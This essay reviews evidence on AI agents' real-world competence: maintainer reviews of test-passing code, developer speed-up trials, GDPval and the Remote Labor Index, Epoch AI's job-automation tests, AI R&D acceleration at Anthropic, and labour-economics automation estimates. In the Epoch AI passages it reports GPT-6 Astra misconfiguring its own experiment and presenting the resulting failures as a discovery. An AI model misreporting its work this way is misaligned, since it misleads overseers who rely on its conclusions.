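The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that human developers had written and the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes were acceptable 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. The models' scores from the maintainers were still about 24 points lower than their scores from the tests after this adjustment, and about 35 points lower without it. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the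 tests.

Half is much better than the August result of none, but the studies differed in several ways. The March study included newer models, and METR told the maintainers to ignore whether a change came with its own tests, a requirement that all four passing changes had failed in August. The changes were also much smaller, and reviewers have less to object to in a shorter change. The human versions averaged about 17 lines in March, compared with more than 500 in August. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from better models.

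METR also found that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 points a year. The evidence for this trend is weak, because the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only the best models of their time, and it reversed for one of the three projects. METR doesn't interpret the gap between the two scores as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had only one attempt at each task, whereas human developers usually get to revise their work after a review.

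OpenAI points out that automated tests may also reject valid solutions, because developers in open-source projects write them to check one particular change. The task descriptions can be incomplete too, because they were part of long discussions between people. To look for wrongly rejected solutions, METR had maintainers review some changes that had failed the tests, and found a valid one in only one of 27 tasks.

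### How much faster people work with AI

These reviews test an agent working alone, but most developers work with AI. METR's first trial of this combination, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in early 2025. The developers split larger projects into tasks of an hour or two, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR found this surprising because the best models could already pass the tests on 40% to 52% of the SWE-bench tasks. It is a little less surprising given the later finding that many changes that passed the tests were unacceptable.

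A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first trial and by 4% for new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers even these results unreliable, largely because of problems that arose from treating work as a list of separate tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers left out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so the time they recorded for a task no longer measured how much of their day it took. Lower pay than in the first trial probably also made people less willing to take part.

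METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, and a reanalysis offers some support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on the tasks that developers had expected to finish much faster with AI. If the tasks that developers left out resembled those, including them would raise the average.

In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave all participants the same task so that developers could not choose their own. They had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training an AI model run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because both groups used AI, this doesn't measure the speed-up over working without it. Fixing the task also excludes one possible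 effect of better tools, which is that people may choose different work.

### Professional tasks and freelance projects

Two benchmarks published within weeks of each other in 2025 seem to show that task size has a very large effect. OpenAI's GDPval consists of single pieces of professional work, such as a legal brief or a financial spreadsheet. The Remote Labor Index, from the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, consists of whole projects that clients had paid freelancers to do.

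| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 240 projects in 23 categories |
| Average human time | about 7 hours | about 29 hours (median 11.5) |
| What counts as success | Experts rate the result as good as a professional's, or better | Evaluators think a reasonable client would accept it in place of the freelancer's work |
| GPT-5's score | 38.8% | 1.7% |

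Manus, the best agent at the launch of the Remote Labor Index, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Scale AI also reports that those six were worth $1,720, or about 1.2% of the collection's total value. Weighting projects by price roughly halves the score because the projects Manus completed were cheaper than average.

Length can explain only part of the fall in GPT-5's success rate from 38.8% on the tasks to 1.7% on the projects. Its odds of success fell by a factor of about 37. On METR's logistic curve with a steepness of 1, the projects would have to be about 37 times as long as the tasks to produce that fall, but on average they are about four times as long.

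The kind of work also differs. Many of the freelance projects require video, animation, architectural drawings or audio, while GDPval has more documents, slides and spreadsheets. An agent that can write a legal brief but can't view the animations it makes would do badly on the Remote Labor Index even if every project took ten minutes. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* warned that time horizons vary enormously between fields. Measured the same way, chess computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days.

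The failures on the Remote Labor Index also suggest several causes. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% were below the quality a client would accept, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with videos cut short, source files missing or folders left empty. A file may be missing because the agent lost track of a long project or because its tools couldn't produce it. To test the effect of size, researchers would have to split the same projects into parts and see whether agents could do those parts.

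The scores in the table are also more than a year old. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83.0% of GDPval comparisons. That figure can't be compared with the Remote Labor Index's launch results, because GPT-5.4 is much stronger than any of the agents tested at launch.

The choice of occupations also affects GDPval's average. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise it for selecting fields by their share of the economy, because the effect of AI is very uneven. Their benchmark concentrates on fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. Both choices are reasonable, but the resulting averages measure different things, and neither describes a particular job.

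Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' jobs, starting with one researcher who tried to get AI agents to do a few tasks from his work. The agents failed every task. The organisation later extended this to tasks from several of its jobs, including graphic design and planning research, and graded the results against the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but that a manager would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

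The models may have met the easier criteria, so the 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A rubric can give credit for running the experiment, analysing the data and writing a clear report even when one wrong setting has made the conclusion worthless.

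Epoch AI also removed a task from the test once the models could do it. Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so the organisation now partly automates that step. The average is therefore harder to interpret as a measure of how much of the job AI can do, because the test leaves out work that employees have already handed to AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and again none met the standard for employees.

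### Whole research projects

Research is a hard case for Cotra's argument because the plan changes with the results. A team building an online shop can decide in advance what the checkout has to do, but a researcher may not know what the second experiment should be until the first is finished.

Partial credit is also hard to interpret in research. Suppose an agent has to invent a method for training AI models, and its method gives a tenth of the improvement of the best human method. A lab might gladly use the method, but the agent would have failed a test of whether AI can replace a researcher.

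In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI answered the title question of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* in its subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise." In its pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra presented a mistake in its own setup as a discovery. An overseer who read only the model's conclusions could have believed that claim.

METR's newest tests also suggest that AI can't yet do the whole job. Newsroom America reports that the models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development.

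AI can still speed up research that it can't do alone. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Estimating the effect on research requires a model of how coding combines with the other work. Suppose research output is the square root of the product of the amount of code and the amount of everything else, so that doubling both doubles the output. Then eight times as much code, with everything else unchanged, would give about 2.8 times as much research.

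Kwa tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. But he assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If the agents write longer code for the same purpose, or if people run more experiments that aren't worth running, the true effect is smaller. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Evaluators can also measure how fast a whole organisation makes progress, rather than measuring the parts of its work. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic in this way, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times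 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

This design avoids adding up AI's effects on separate tasks, since time saved in coding but lost in reviewing would not speed up the company. But METR still had to measure the company's progress by its models' scores, mostly on tasks with clear answers. If the models improved more slowly at open-ended work, the overall acceleration would be lower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

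By then Cotra had become more confident about the overall effect. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published in November, she concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had probably already passed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which is roughly a doubling of the pace because of AI. She had not seen the redacted evidence. Her conclusion doesn't conflict with Epoch AI's view that AI can't yet automate the research, because people can work twice as fast with agents that would fail if nobody corrected them.

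### Occupations and the tasks within them

Labour economists had a similar dispute years before agents could do any of this work. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at 9%.

Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers which of 70 occupations were automatable, meaning that computers could do all of their tasks. They then chose nine features from O*NET, a US government database that describes occupations. These features, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, make work hard to automate. Frey and Osborne trained a statistical model to predict the researchers' answers from the features, and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of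 US workers.

This method treats everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. Bookkeeping clerks had a probability of 98%, so the estimate counted all of them as high-risk. Arntz and colleagues objected that people with the same job title do different things. In an international survey of what people do at work, only 24% of those clerks could do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact.

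They therefore gave each worker in the survey the Frey and Osborne probability for that worker's occupation, then fitted a model that predicted the probability from what the worker reported doing. The model could give two clerks different probabilities if they reported doing different work. With the same 70% threshold, the model classified 9% of US workers as being at high risk.

Arntz and colleagues isolated the cause of the gap in a later paper (2017). When they applied the occupation-level method to their survey data, 38% of US jobs came out at high risk. When they allowed for differences between workers in the same occupation, the figure fell to 9%. Changing the data therefore accounts for nine points of the gap between 47% and 9%, and changing the level of analysis accounts for the other 29.

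The 70% threshold magnifies the effect of switching from occupations to individual workers. Suppose an occupation has a probability of 75%, and its four workers have individual probabilities of 95%, 75%, 65% and 65%. Their average is also 75%, but the occupation-level method counts all four workers as high-risk, while the individual method counts two. Splitting could have the opposite effect in an occupation with a probability of 60%, since one of its workers might be above 70%.

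Part of the drop may also be statistical. Workers' survey answers predict an occupation's probability imperfectly, so the model's predictions are closer to the average than the original ratings are. If half of the workers who gave a certain set of answers were in occupations rated 95% and half in occupations rated 5%, the model would give them all 50%. Fewer people would then be above the threshold even if everyone in each occupation did the same work.

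Frey and Osborne replied that their own method was also based on tasks, because both the researchers' judgements and the O*NET features describe what people in an occupation do. They also objected that Arntz and colleagues had included workers' personal characteristics, such as education, in the model, since a machine that can do a job can do it whatever degree the current employee has. They pointed out that people had misread the 47% as a forecast of unemployment, when it described what might be technically possible.

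A larger study for the OECD gave a figure between the two. Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini estimated in 2018 that 14% of jobs in 32 countries had a probability of automation above 70%, and that another 32% had a probability between 50% and 70%. Lowering the threshold to 50% would therefore raise the share from 14% to 46%, almost exactly Frey and Osborne's figure for the United States. The match is a coincidence, but the size of the increase shows how much of the dispute depends on the choice of threshold.

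These estimates share weaknesses. Arntz and colleagues took their probabilities from Frey and Osborne, whose figures relied on researchers' judgments of 70 occupations. Nobody had tested whether a machine could do the work, so if those judgments were wrong, the 9% is wrong as well.

Most newer estimates have the same limitation. GovAI's *Predicting AI's Impact on Work* explains that researchers usually estimate a task's *exposure* to AI by giving experts a description of the task or applying a rubric, without observing AI at work. One common definition counts a task as exposed if AI could double the productivity of the person doing it. Every task in an occupation could therefore count as exposed even if AI couldn't complete any of them alone, as with the software changes that still needed 26 minutes of a developer's time.

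Epoch AI has made a similar list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Such a list can show which parts of the work are changing, and researchers can update it as models improve. But a high average could hide one task that still needs a person, and the ratings leave out the work of deciding what to do next unless it is listed as a task. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may have missed some tasks.
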